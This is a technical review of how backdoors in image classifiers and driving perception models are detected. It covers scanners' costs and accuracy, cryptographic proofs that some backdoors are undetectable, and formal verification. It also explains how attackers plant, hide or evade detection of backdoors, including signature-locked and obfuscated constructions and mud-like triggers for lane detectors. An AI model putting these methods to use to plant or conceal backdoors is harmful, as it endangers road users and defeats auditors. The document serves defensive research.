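Larger networks are much slower to scan. On a Quadro RTX 6000, Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours, or 3.7 minutes per label, to search the 1,000 labels of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At this speed, scanning a 43-class network of similar size would take 2.6 hours for single labels and 4.6 days for pairs.

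### Searching fewer labels

Most of this effort goes into labels that have nothing to do with the backdoor. Neural Cleanse has a shortcut that optimises a mask for every label for ten steps, then continues only with the smallest masks. This often discards the right label, because its mask can start large and shrink later. Shen and colleagues found that, with this shortcut, Neural Cleanse classified only 58% of models correctly on average in the first four rounds of TrojAI, where about half of the models had backdoors.

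Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, selects neurons instead of labels. It raises the output of individual neurons and checks whether this switches many clean images to the same label. It then reconstructs a trigger by searching for a pattern that activates the neurons with the strongest effect. Its weak point is the selection, which can miss the neuron that carries the backdoor. In one TrojAI model, that neuron ranked 134th, and ABS examined only the top ten. ABS classified 62% to 79% of the models in each round correctly and took 9 to 25 minutes per model on average.

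K-Arm, the method of Shen and colleagues, keeps every label as a candidate but gives more optimisation to the most promising ones. It is named after a classic problem in which a gambler must choose which of several slot machines to play next. K-Arm first gives each label, or pair of labels, two short rounds of optimisation. It then usually continues with the candidate that has the best score, which depends on how small its trigger is and how fast the trigger has been shrinking. In 30% of rounds it picks a candidate at random, so one with a poor early score can still improve.

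A model with 43 classes has 1,849 candidates (43 single target labels and 1,806 source-target pairs), and even two rounds for each take a long time. K-Arm therefore screens them first, using only forward passes. A network trained on poisoned stop signs labelled "speed limit" also learns to associate ordinary features of stop signs with that label, so "speed limit" tends to score fairly high even on clean stop signs. K-Arm keeps a pair only if the target label ranks in the top quarter for at least 90% of the source images. A similar rule for single labels reduced the 1,000 candidates of an ImageNet model to 20.

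K-Arm also reduces false alarms from signs that look alike. A small change can turn a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign, and a similarly small change can turn it back. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction, so K-Arm searches in both directions and compares the results.

On TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, basic K-Arm averaged 79% accuracy and 1,773 seconds per model. Screening cut the time to 138 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding the two-way check raised the time to 278 seconds and the accuracy to 89%. Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds per model and reached 57% accuracy. On ImageNet models with a backdoor that worked on every class, K-Arm with screening took under four minutes and classified all 14 models correctly. ABS also classified all 14 correctly but took 82 minutes.

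An attacker who knows about the screening can train the network to keep the target label's score low on clean images. Shen and colleagues tried this on ten CIFAR-10 models. As they strengthened the countermeasure, K-Arm's detection rate fell from 100% to 70% and then 40%, but the models' ordinary accuracy also fell, from 80% to 71% and then 66%. A buyer who sets a minimum accuracy would probably reject such a model. Even without the countermeasure, the true target label never ranked first in about 10% of backdoored models.

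### Searching without access to the weights

DeBackdoor, a method by Popovic and colleagues, needs only forward passes, so an auditor can use it without the model's weights. It searches for the trigger by simulated annealing. It starts with a random patch and repeatedly changes a pixel, the position or the shape, keeping any change that makes the trigger more effective. Early on, it also accepts many changes that make the trigger less effective, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre patch, and it accepts fewer of them as the search goes on.

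DeBackdoor measures how close the target label comes to overtaking the most probable other label on each image. Counting how many images change label would be a poor guide, because most small improvements to a trigger don't change any labels. The auditor therefore needs the probabilities of all the labels, not just the most probable one.

Searching one label for a patch trigger takes 10,000 steps with 32 images each, or about 320,000 forward passes. On an NVIDIA V100, this took 60 seconds for a traffic-sign classifier, so 43 labels would take about 43 minutes. The researchers also searched for three other kinds of trigger: a pattern blended over the whole image, a slight warping and faint noise. All four searches would take about an hour and a half. If a sealed perception unit accepts only 30 images a second, searching all 43 labels for patches alone would take more than five days.

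Popovic and colleagues compared the detection rates of several scanners on another sign classifier, with false positive rates of 5% or lower throughout. They took most of the figures for competing methods from an earlier paper, so small differences between methods mean little.

| Trigger | Source classes | Neural Cleanse | ABS | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | All | 100% | 56% | 100% |
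| Pattern blended over the image | All | 100% | 62% | 98% |
| Colour filter | All | 51% | 34% | 96% |
| Patch | One | 21% | 43% | 100% |
| Pattern blended over the image | One | 33% | 26% | 76% |
| Colour filter | One | 4% | 13% | 74% |

Neural Cleanse was designed to find small or simple triggers that work on every class, and it remains excellent at that. DeBackdoor is much better at finding single-class backdoors, but it still misses about a quarter of those that use a blended pattern or a filter.

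### Searching without clean images

The methods above also need clean images, at least a few for each class. Researchers have tried to reduce this requirement. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) describes a search that can start from random noise and looks for patterns that strongly activate the network's neurons. In the comparison by Popovic and colleagues, this search found only 23% of the patch backdoors that worked on every class in the sign classifier. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) presents a method that reconstructs a trigger from one clean image.

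A search over raw pixels can also find an adversarial pattern, which looks like noise and works on clean models too, so it is little evidence of a backdoor. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the suspect classifier's gradients steer the picture away from the source label and towards the target label. The generator tends to produce realistic shapes, which narrows the search, and extra noise at each step disrupts fragile adversarial patterns. DISTIL then adds the finished picture to images of the source class and measures how far their labels shift. The reconstruction needs no clean images, but this measurement uses some.

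On sign classifiers with patch backdoors, DISTIL reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for K-Arm and 75.6% for Neural Cleanse. On TrojAI, K-Arm did better in round 1 (90.0% against 82.9%) and round 3, while DISTIL did better in rounds 2, 4 and 11. In round 11, where models had up to 130 classes and up to four triggers, DISTIL scored 80.4% against K-Arm's 61.7%. Mirzaei and colleagues' K-Arm scores for rounds 2 to 4 are about ten points lower than those reported by K-Arm's developers, Shen and colleagues, who left out models with filter triggers. That may explain part of the gap.

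DISTIL normally searches every pair of source and target classes. The supplement to *DISTIL* gives average times per model on an RTX A5000 of about four minutes in round 1, 2.1 hours in round 4 and 14.4 hours in round 11. A faster version pairs each target only with the class least similar to it according to the network. With 130 classes, this reduces the number of searches from 16,770 to 130, and the time in round 11 fell to 12 minutes. Mirzaei and colleagues report that the fast version detects backdoors equally well. It could still miss a backdoor that works only on a class it skipped, such as one that makes the network classify a 30 km/h sign as an 80 km/h sign.

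### The bill for a supernet

For a supernet, these times are multiplied by the number of configurations the auditor scans. In Oygenblik and colleagues' experiments, the average search took 66 scans, and the hardest condition required 748 for 95% confidence. The table multiplies measured scan times by each number, assuming the scans run on one GPU.

| Scan | Processor | One scan | 66 scans | 748 scans |
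|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast DISTIL, TrojAI round 4 | RTX A5000 | 4 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days |
| K-Arm with both additions, TrojAI rounds 2–4 | Quadro RTX 6000 | 5 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days |
| DeBackdoor, patches only, 43 labels | V100 | 43 minutes | 2 days | 22 days |
| Full DISTIL, TrojAI round 4 | RTX A5000 | 2.1 hours | 6 days | 65 days |
| Pair search, scaled up to 43 classes | Tesla M60 | 3.9 hours | 11 days | 4 months |
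| Neural Cleanse, TrojAI rounds 2–4 | Quadro RTX 6000 | over 8 hours | over 23 days | over 8 months |

The choice of scanner therefore changes the cost by a factor of more than 100, at least as much as the number of configurations does. All of these processors date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones would be faster. But the scanned models were image classifiers, most of them small, and a vehicle's perception network may be much larger. The totals also depend on those experiments' generous definition of "detectable", so a real search could take far longer.

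A manufacturer could use a fast scanner on hundreds of configurations and a slower one on the few that its cars use most. Reese and colleagues rate reconstruction as more powerful than weight analysis but more computationally intensive, which is another reason to limit the slowest scans to those few.

### Triggers outside the search

All of these scanners look for a trigger of a particular form. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *CatchBackdoor* that reconstruction methods commonly assume a small trigger that looks the same in every image. An attacker can instead choose a large trigger that varies between images.

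Large triggers are hard to reconstruct because the search favours small masks. If the auditor relaxes that preference, clean models look suspicious too. Popovic and colleagues ran into this problem on images of handwritten digits, which were 28 by 28 pixels with triggers of up to ten by ten. A patch that size can turn one digit into another, so it can change the label in a clean network as well. DeBackdoor's ROC-AUC was 0.9 on the digits, compared with 1.0 on the other datasets.

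A semantic trigger is an ordinary part of the scene. In one experiment, the attacker made a network misclassify rams only when they stood in a green meadow. No small patch corresponds to a meadow, and Neural Cleanse found none of these backdoors. ABS found 31%, and DeBackdoor found all of them without false alarms. DeBackdoor's result suggests that a network with a semantic backdoor can also respond to simpler patterns.

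Input-dependent triggers change from image to image. Some attacks bend each picture slightly, and others add different noise to each one. Popovic and colleagues found that training such a backdoor often leaves a fixed pattern that also activates it, and their method, DeBackdoor, separated clean from backdoored models perfectly for both kinds of attack. For the bending attack, however, they searched the range of settings published by its inventors, so an attacker who used a different distortion would be harder to catch. They compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which depends on a list of known threats.

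Such results can be uncertain, as tests of K-Arm show. Shen and colleagues reported that its screening step caught all eight models they tested with one input-dependent attack, four trained on CIFAR-10 and four on traffic signs. Mirzaei and colleagues later tested K-Arm on the same type of attack and the same datasets and measured 58% and 57% accuracy, compared with 93% and 91% for DISTIL. Shen and colleagues' test was very small, and they had adjusted the screening threshold for it.

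Jin and colleagues avoid assumptions about the trigger's size by first finding the neurons that most influence a decision, then gradually changing the input to increase that influence. In a backdoored network, different starting images tend to reach the same label, and the method raises an alarm when more than half of them do. They report roughly twice the detection performance of earlier methods on stealthy attacks. The method still requires the model's weights, and it assumes a single trigger with a single target label.

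The mask-and-pattern formula stamps one image, so it cannot describe a trigger that unfolds over time. A scanner could give each frame of a video its own mask and pattern, but ten frames of 32 by 32 pixels would require 40,960 adjustable numbers, compared with 4,096 for a single image. The auditor would also need clean video to stamp them on, and would have to decide how many frames the trigger might last.

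## Can any audit prove that a model is clean?

No known audit can rule out every possible backdoor in a finished model. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of backdoor, no efficient audit can do noticeably better than guessing if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes exhaustive search. Auditors can sometimes prove narrower claims, such as that no small patch will reliably fool a small network.

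### A backdoor locked by a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to plant a backdoor in any classifier using a digital signature scheme. In such a scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't feasibly forge one. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The model returns the attacker's chosen answer if the signature is valid, and the original network's answer otherwise.

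A signature takes up little room in an image. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255, and changing the last binary digit of a value alters it by only 1. A common type of signature has 512 bits, so it would fit into the last digits of a sixth of the values without anyone seeing the difference.

To detect the backdoor, an auditor who can only query the model has to find an input on which it differs from the original network. Every such input contains a valid signature, so an efficient audit that found one would be forging a signature and breaking the signature scheme. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it. If it holds, DeBackdoor and every other efficient method that relies on queries alone will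 miss this backdoor.

An auditor who has the model's weights can't find a triggering input either, but may notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide. A manufacturer could reject a road-sign classifier for containing unexplained cryptographic arithmetic, even without learning what the arithmetic does.

The trigger is also hard to put in front of a camera. Each signature fits only one message, so someone who intercepts a triggered image can't reuse its signature on another, but a printed sticker won't work either if the message changes from frame to frame. Camera noise would also scramble the last digits, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the trigger less fragile. The attack best suits someone who can alter the digital image between the camera and the network. An attacker could use one fixed secret pattern instead,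 but anyone who photographed it could copy it.

### When the auditor can read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from an auditor with the weights and the training data, but only for two simple types of network. The main one uses random Fourier features. It has a single hidden layer and classifies an input *x* by the sign of

Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)).

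An honest trainer draws the numbers in *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and trains only the output weights *wᵢ*. The attacker does the same, but draws the numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to *x* then shifts the angle inside each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, which flips the classification.

The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses, so a buyer who supplied those numbers could prevent the attack. Telling the tampered numbers from untampered ones is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several new encryption standards rely on the difficulty of such problems. The other construction is for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output their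 input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that someone without the secret to the Fourier construction can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those found with it. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no real advantage, even though it is undetectable.

Their own construction does give its owner an advantage, and it works for deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The trainer generates the matrix together with a secret pattern, which makes a large change to any input but has almost no effect on the output. A usual trigger does the reverse, changing the output a lot with a small change to the input. Honestly trained networks of this type also have such patterns,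 but nobody can feasibly find them. The weights of honest and backdoored models follow nearly the same probability distribution, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The main difference is the trainer's knowledge, which no examination of the file can reveal. However, vehicle perception networks normally train their first layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

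### Ordinary image classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the approach to standard pretrained image classifiers. They alter only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Each altered column of weights *w* becomes

*w* + noise + *ξs*,

where *s* is a secret direction with few non-zero entries and *ξ* is a random number. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that produces a strong signal along *s*, and the altered layers pass that signal on to the target label.

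The proof compares this model with one that has the noise but not the term *ξs*. Choudhary and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the noise alone almost never changes a prediction, so a sound detector should pass the noise-only model. Telling the two models apart amounts to sparse PCA detection, the problem of deciding whether a set of random vectors varies slightly more along one unknown, sparse direction. In a layer with 512 inputs, *s* would involve 22 of them, and there are about 10³⁸ ways to choose 22. Researchers believe no efficient method solves the problem when the signal is weak enough.

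The results on German traffic signs are much less clear-cut than the theorem. The table gives averages over ten runs, with standard deviations for the attack success rate.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% ± 27.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% ± 28.7 |
| Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% ± 23.9 |

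The noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the complete backdoor lowered the accuracy of the two convolutional networks by seven or eight points. An auditor who knew the original accuracy could often spot the backdoored version by measuring accuracy again. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers become wider and guarantees nothing for a particular size. The vision transformer is more worrying because its accuracy barely fell.

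Choudhary and colleagues also tested three scanners, including Neural Cleanse. Across all datasets, the scanners' detection rate differed from their false positive rate by only 12 percentage points on average, which is close to guessing. However, a manufacturer doesn't have to accept the noise-only model as clean. If it could recognise unexplained noise in the weights, it could refuse any model with such noise.

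*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also aims to make backdoors in modern classifiers cryptographically undetectable. The gap between the theorems and the networks in use has narrowed since 2022.

### Hiding the backdoor by obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The strongest form that cryptographers know how to build in theory is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and behave identically, no efficient method can tell which of them produced a given version obfuscated this way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses this technique to hide a backdoor from an auditor who has all the weights. The paper assumes that honest suppliers also obfuscate their models, perhaps to protect trade secrets.

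An honest supplier converts the trained network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The attacker does the same but adds a password check before obfuscating. The check runs the user's password through a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, and compares the result with a stored string.

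To see why the auditor can't detect the check, suppose the stored string were truly random. Almost no long strings are possible outputs of the generator, so no password would work and the check would never do anything. The circuit would behave exactly like the honest one, and obfuscation would hide the difference in their code. If a real output of the generator replaced the random string, one password would work. An auditor who noticed the replacement could tell the generator's output from true randomness, which is assumed to be infeasible. The circuit also checks a signature, so one triggered input doesn't help anyone make another.

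The construction works for any training method, but Kalavasis and colleagues call it purely theoretical. Current forms of this obfuscation are far too inefficient for practical use, and a network rebuilt from an obfuscated circuit would be very unlikely to process a camera frame in 33 milliseconds. A manufacturer can also refuse to buy obfuscated models.

### Detection as a statistical test

The constructions so far require the attacker to control the model or its random numbers. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who can only replace some of the training data. They ask whether a single detector could work for every kind of clean data and every backdoor. To make the task easier, they let the detector inspect the training set and give it the exact probability distribution of clean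 data. Even so, if the number of possible examples is infinite, any detector has at least one case in which it does no better than random guessing.

For a finite number of possible examples |X|, the training set must contain at least roughly

√(β |X| ln(1/2α))

examples, where α is the permitted error rate and β limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. For LISA, a set of US traffic-sign images, |X| is 256³⁰⁷²⁰⁰. With α = 10% and β = 0.1%, the training set would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁹⁰⁴ images.

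The square root comes from the same arithmetic as the birthday problem. If clean images are drawn uniformly at random from all |X| possible images, and the attacker draws the same way from a secret fraction β of them, such as 0.1%, the poisoned training set looks exactly like a clean one until some image appears twice. Repeats become likely only after about √(β |X|) draws.

That example also shows why we can infer little about a real sign classifier from the number. An image picked uniformly at random from all possible images is almost certain to look like static, while photographs of roads have a lot of structure that a detector can use. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific scenarios, but conclude that every successful detector must make assumptions about the data or the attacker, as Neural Cleanse does when it looks for an unusually small patch.

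### Recognising a triggered input

Detection may be easier when the defender has the suspicious input as well as the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a clean yes-or-no function and a distribution of inputs, and the trigger is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must then produce an altered function that gives a different answer from the clean one on the trigger but disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

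With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of the given type can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender uses the suspect function to label a small sample of ordinary inputs, learns a new function from them and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. A small sample probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the new function tends to lack the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

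The defender's error is at most about 15*d*ε, based on the constants in the proof sketch. If *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the bound is 1.5%. If ε is one in 10,000, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Large neural networks can have a VC dimension (*d*) in the millions or higher, so the guarantee would require an extremely rare trigger. The general strategy also takes exponential time, although an efficient version exists for any type of function that can be learned efficiently.

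Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on logical circuits in general. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient runtime check can work for all neural networks either.

They also found that decision trees take very little computation to defend. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer, and a rare backdoor usually has to be at the end of a long series. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a uniformly random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 questions or more. The defender can therefore check an input by counting the questions, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Nobody has found a similarly simple rule for neural networks.

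These positive results depend on the trigger being random. If attackers could choose the trigger, as they can with a sticker on a stop sign, Christiano and colleagues say inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. The negative result for circuits still applies, because choosing the trigger only gives the attacker more freedom.

### Proving that no small patch works

Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a defined set. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, apply it to patches of three by three pixels on images of handwritten digits. They let the nine pixels take any value from black to white and leave the rest of the image unchanged. The verifier calculates, layer by layer, upper and lower bounds on what the network can output. If the target label's highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible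 score, no patch in that position can make the network choose the target for that image. The verifier checks all 26 × 26 = 676 positions of the patch.

Pham and Sun tested 51 networks, taking each of the ten digits in turn as the target. In each case they tried to prove that no patch could make the network classify every image in a set of up to 100 as that digit. They succeeded in 455 of 510 cases. A failed proof doesn't imply a backdoor, because the bounds may be too loose to settle the question.

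This proof rules out only triggers that work on every image tested. A trigger that works on 95% of images would work on all of 80 random images less than 2% of the time, so it could still be present. Pham and Sun therefore tested many random sets of five images. A trigger with a 90% success rate would work on all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the verifier could clear at most about 41% of the sets. If it clears significantly more, the auditor can conclude that no such trigger exists, with a small, known risk of error. This test cleared three of six networks for all ten digits and a fourth for nine. These four had between 30 and 250 hidden neurons, and checking each one took from half an hour to eight hours on a 16-core computer.

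The verifier's search also found patches for two digits with a success rate of at least 80% in a network trained on clean data, so these patches are natural backdoors.

The guarantee covers only a patch that looks the same and sits in the same place on every image. A proof for a large square also covers any smaller shape inside it, but larger squares make the bounds looser. Patterns blended over the whole image are even harder to verify, and Pham and Sun exclude triggers that vary freely from image to image.

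### Why larger networks are so much harder

The bounds are approximate because exact answers can take far too long to compute. Each ReLU is either on or off. Once the verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. But 30 ReLUs have 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, and 250 have about 10⁷⁵. Verifiers can skip many of these, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

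Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check but nobody knows an efficient method of finding one. The proof encodes logical puzzles as networks. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network of such units can represent any list of "at least one of these must be true" conditions, with "not *a*" written as 1 − *a*. The network can reach its maximum output exactly when all the conditions can hold at once, and deciding whether they can is a standard NP-complete problem.

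Approximate verifiers can handle much larger networks. The largest network in Pham and Sun's 100-image experiment had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 2.9 million weights, and checking it took around four hours per target digit. Tools such as α,β-CROWN work on networks with millions of weights, but mostly for the easier problem of checking whether a slight change to one particular image can alter its label.

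Pham and Sun estimate that the work grows with the square of the number of layers, the cube of the number of neurons in the widest layer, and the number of pixels. Doubling the width of every layer therefore multiplies the work by eight. A camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 2,600 times as many pixels as one of their digit images, and it would also need a larger network, which would add more work.

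In a supernet, each configuration needs its own proof. Random sampling doesn't help, because a proof for 66 configurations doesn't guarantee anything about the rest. At the speed of the 1,024-neuron network, with five digits processed in parallel, one configuration would take about eight hours. Twelve would take four days and 243 would take 80 days, even though this network only reads single digits. A verifier could perhaps treat the choice of configuration as another unknown and check them all together, but the bounds would probably become too loose to prove anything.

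### What a passed scan is worth

A scan can still be useful without proving that a model is clean. Suppose, as before, that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A model that passes then has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of containing a backdoor. If the scanner can't detect a tenth of all backdoors and catches 95% of the rest, the chance is about 1 in 6,500. If it can't detect half of them, the chance is about 1 in 1,800, so the scan has only cut the risk by about half. Running the same scanner again wouldn't find the backdoors it can't detect. The auditor would need a method that misses different backdoors, or a defence that can disable a backdoor without finding it.

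These error rates are uncertain because, as Pichler and colleagues observe, almost all defence papers test only backdoored models and don't report how often the method flags clean ones. Nobody knows how many real attackers would use a backdoor that scanners can't detect. The theorems show only that such backdoors can exist. Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and DeBackdoor, however, all catch many ordinary poisoned models.

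The attacker's access is a better guide to how far a passed scan can be trusted. A dishonest supplier can add a signature checker, choose the random numbers or obfuscate the finished network, while someone who can only slip altered photographs into a training set can't do any of these. A carmaker that buys a finished network should therefore put less trust in a passed scan than a carmaker that trains its own.

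## What do backdoors in driving systems look like, and do existing scanners work on them?

Researchers have planted backdoors in many of the learned models that a car might use, from lane detectors to language models that recommend manoeuvres, but they have built scanners for only some of these models. The best-tested scanner for object detectors catches most backdoors of one type and none of another. Lane detectors, trajectory predictors and driving language models appear to have no tested scanner.

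### Why a search by label doesn't carry over

Neural Cleanse can search label by label because a sign classifier returns one label per image. An object detector instead returns a list of boxes, each with a position, size, class and confidence score. A lane detector returns curves. A trajectory predictor returns the paths it expects other road users to take, and a planner returns a path for the car itself.

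This makes the number of possible wrong answers much larger. If an object detector considers 10,000 candidate boxes in an image and has 80 classes, it can attach one label to one box in 800,000 ways. An attacker might also want to remove a box or add a false one. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) points out that detectors have separate branches for locating and classifying objects, which allows more sophisticated attacks than a classifier does.

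Models that output curves or paths have no classes for a scanner to search one by one. Suppose an auditor describes a lane line by its sideways position at ten distances ahead of the car, and considers shifts of up to half a metre either way in steps of 10 centimetres. Each position has 11 possible values, so there are 11¹⁰ possible lines, or about 26 billion. The auditor could instead run two searches, one for a pattern that pushes the whole line as far left as possible and one for a pattern that pushes it right. But two results are too few for an outlier test, as with two-class networks, so the auditor would need another standard for what is suspicious, probably from running the same searches on clean lane detectors.

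The triggers also differ from the small, fixed patch that most reconstruction methods are designed to find. Researchers have used mud, a delivery rider and a pair of overtaking cars.

### Lane detectors and dirty lenses

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes the first physical backdoor attack on lane detection. The researchers tested several types of lane detector on large datasets and on physical vehicles, and reported that the backdoor withstood the leading defences of the time.

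A fixed trigger looks different as the distance and angle change, so it is unreliable in front of a moving car. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a pattern that has no fixed shape, so that mud or dirt on the road or the camera lens could activate the backdoor. They tested the attack digitally and physically on several common lane detectors. Its success rate exceeded that of earlier attacks by 25.15% on average.

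Mud has no fixed shape or position, so a scanner that optimises one fixed patch could easily miss this backdoor. An auditor could instead add many kinds of simulated dirt to clean road images and measure how far the lane lines move. Dirt also disrupts lane detectors that have no backdoor, so the result means little without a backdoor-free model for comparison. A manufacturer that trains its own lane detectors can produce such a model, but a buyer of a finished camera unit usually can't.

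### Object detectors

A backdoor can make an object detector misclassify objects, overlook them or report objects that aren't there. In a scene-level attack, one trigger affects every object in the image. For *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 216 detectors with such backdoors and 72 clean ones. They kept only backdoored models whose mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for locating and classifying objects, was above 0.6 on ordinary images and below 0.05 with the trigger present.

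ODSCAN, a scanner developed by one of the TrojAI teams, reconstructs triggers for object detectors. According to Reese and colleagues, it first uses a few clean images to select the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack. For each pair, it stamps a candidate trigger near an object and adjusts the trigger so that the detector gives all the candidate boxes the target label. After a few steps, it continues with only the boxes that respond most strongly. It also restricts the trigger to polygons, because some attackers train the detector to react only to a precise shape.

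The last step is to decide whether the reconstructed trigger indicates a backdoor. This is difficult because an adversarial patch can fool a clean detector more than half the time, while the trigger that ODSCAN reconstructs from a backdoored detector may work only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore measures the confidence of the affected boxes as well as the trigger's success rate.

ODSCAN is much faster than adapted scanners that were originally built for classifiers. In TrojAI's round 10, teams had ten minutes to scan each model. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took 50 hours on average, 300 times the limit, whereas ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. Across 594 models from two rounds, 290 of them backdoored, ODSCAN classified 94% correctly, compared with 61% for six adapted scanners. Its ROC-AUC was 0.951 in round 10 and 0.926 in round 13, which had more varied datasets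 and detector designs.

These results depend on the type of backdoor. Reese and colleagues argue that most detector backdoors use patches, because an attacker would struggle to alter a whole scene in the physical world. The scene-level attacks also use patches, but they don't turn one particular class into another, so there is no pair of classes for ODSCAN's search for likely pairs to find. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that ODSCAN labelled all 288 of their models clean, and increasing the number of optimisation steps from 30 to 100 didn't help. They also varied the trigger's pattern, whereas the version of ODSCAN they tested assumes a solid colour.

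### Detecting a shift in what the detector proposes

DistScan looks for backdoors without reconstructing a trigger. It runs an object detector on clean images and counts how often each class appears among the candidate boxes, before the detector removes overlapping ones. In a clean detector, each class's share of the boxes roughly matches its share of the objects in the training data. Backdoor training shifts these shares even when the trigger is absent. For example, a backdoor that relabels objects as cars tends to make the detector propose cars too often.

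DistScan measures the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let *P* be the distribution of proposed classes, *R* the distribution in the training data and *M* the average of the two. Then

JS(*P*, *R*) = ½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *R* ln(*R*/*M*),

with each sum running over the classes. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they have no class in common. Suppose the training data contain 50% cars, 30% pedestrians and 20% signs. A detector that proposes them in the proportions 48%, 31% and 21% has a divergence of about 0.0002. One that proposes 50%, 10% and 40% has a divergence of 0.043, about 200 times as large.

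The table compares the two scanners on three collections of models.

| Models | Number | ODSCAN | DistScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, rounds 10 and 13 | 594 | 94% accuracy | Not tested |
| Scene-level backdoors | 288 | 50% accuracy | 97% accuracy |
| Further attacks and detector designs | 360 | ROC-AUC 0.58 | ROC-AUC 0.87 |

ODSCAN's result in the last row is worrying because that row includes attacks aimed at particular classes, which are closer to what ODSCAN was designed to find. A scanner's accuracy in one competition may not carry over to a manufacturer's own detectors.

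DistScan's 97% also needs some caution. Wang, Zhao and colleagues set each method's threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the test models, which an auditor with one suspect model can't do. They also validated a way to set the threshold using only clean models. But each comparison included only 18 clean models, so even with a threshold fixed beforehand, zero false alarms would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to 15%. DistScan's accuracy also depends heavily on its settings. For Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, doubling the minimum confidence for counting a box from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut DistScan's accuracy on one dataset from 95% to 68%. Testing Faster R-CNN on whole photographs instead of cropped objects caused a similar drop.

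The auditor also needs to know how many objects of each class were in the training data. A dishonest supplier could give false numbers that match the backdoored model. DistScan doesn't need the weights but needs the candidate boxes, which a sealed perception unit may not reveal. ODSCAN and a related scanner, Django, need access to the weights and training data, according to *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, although Reese and colleagues describe ODSCAN as needing only a few clean images.

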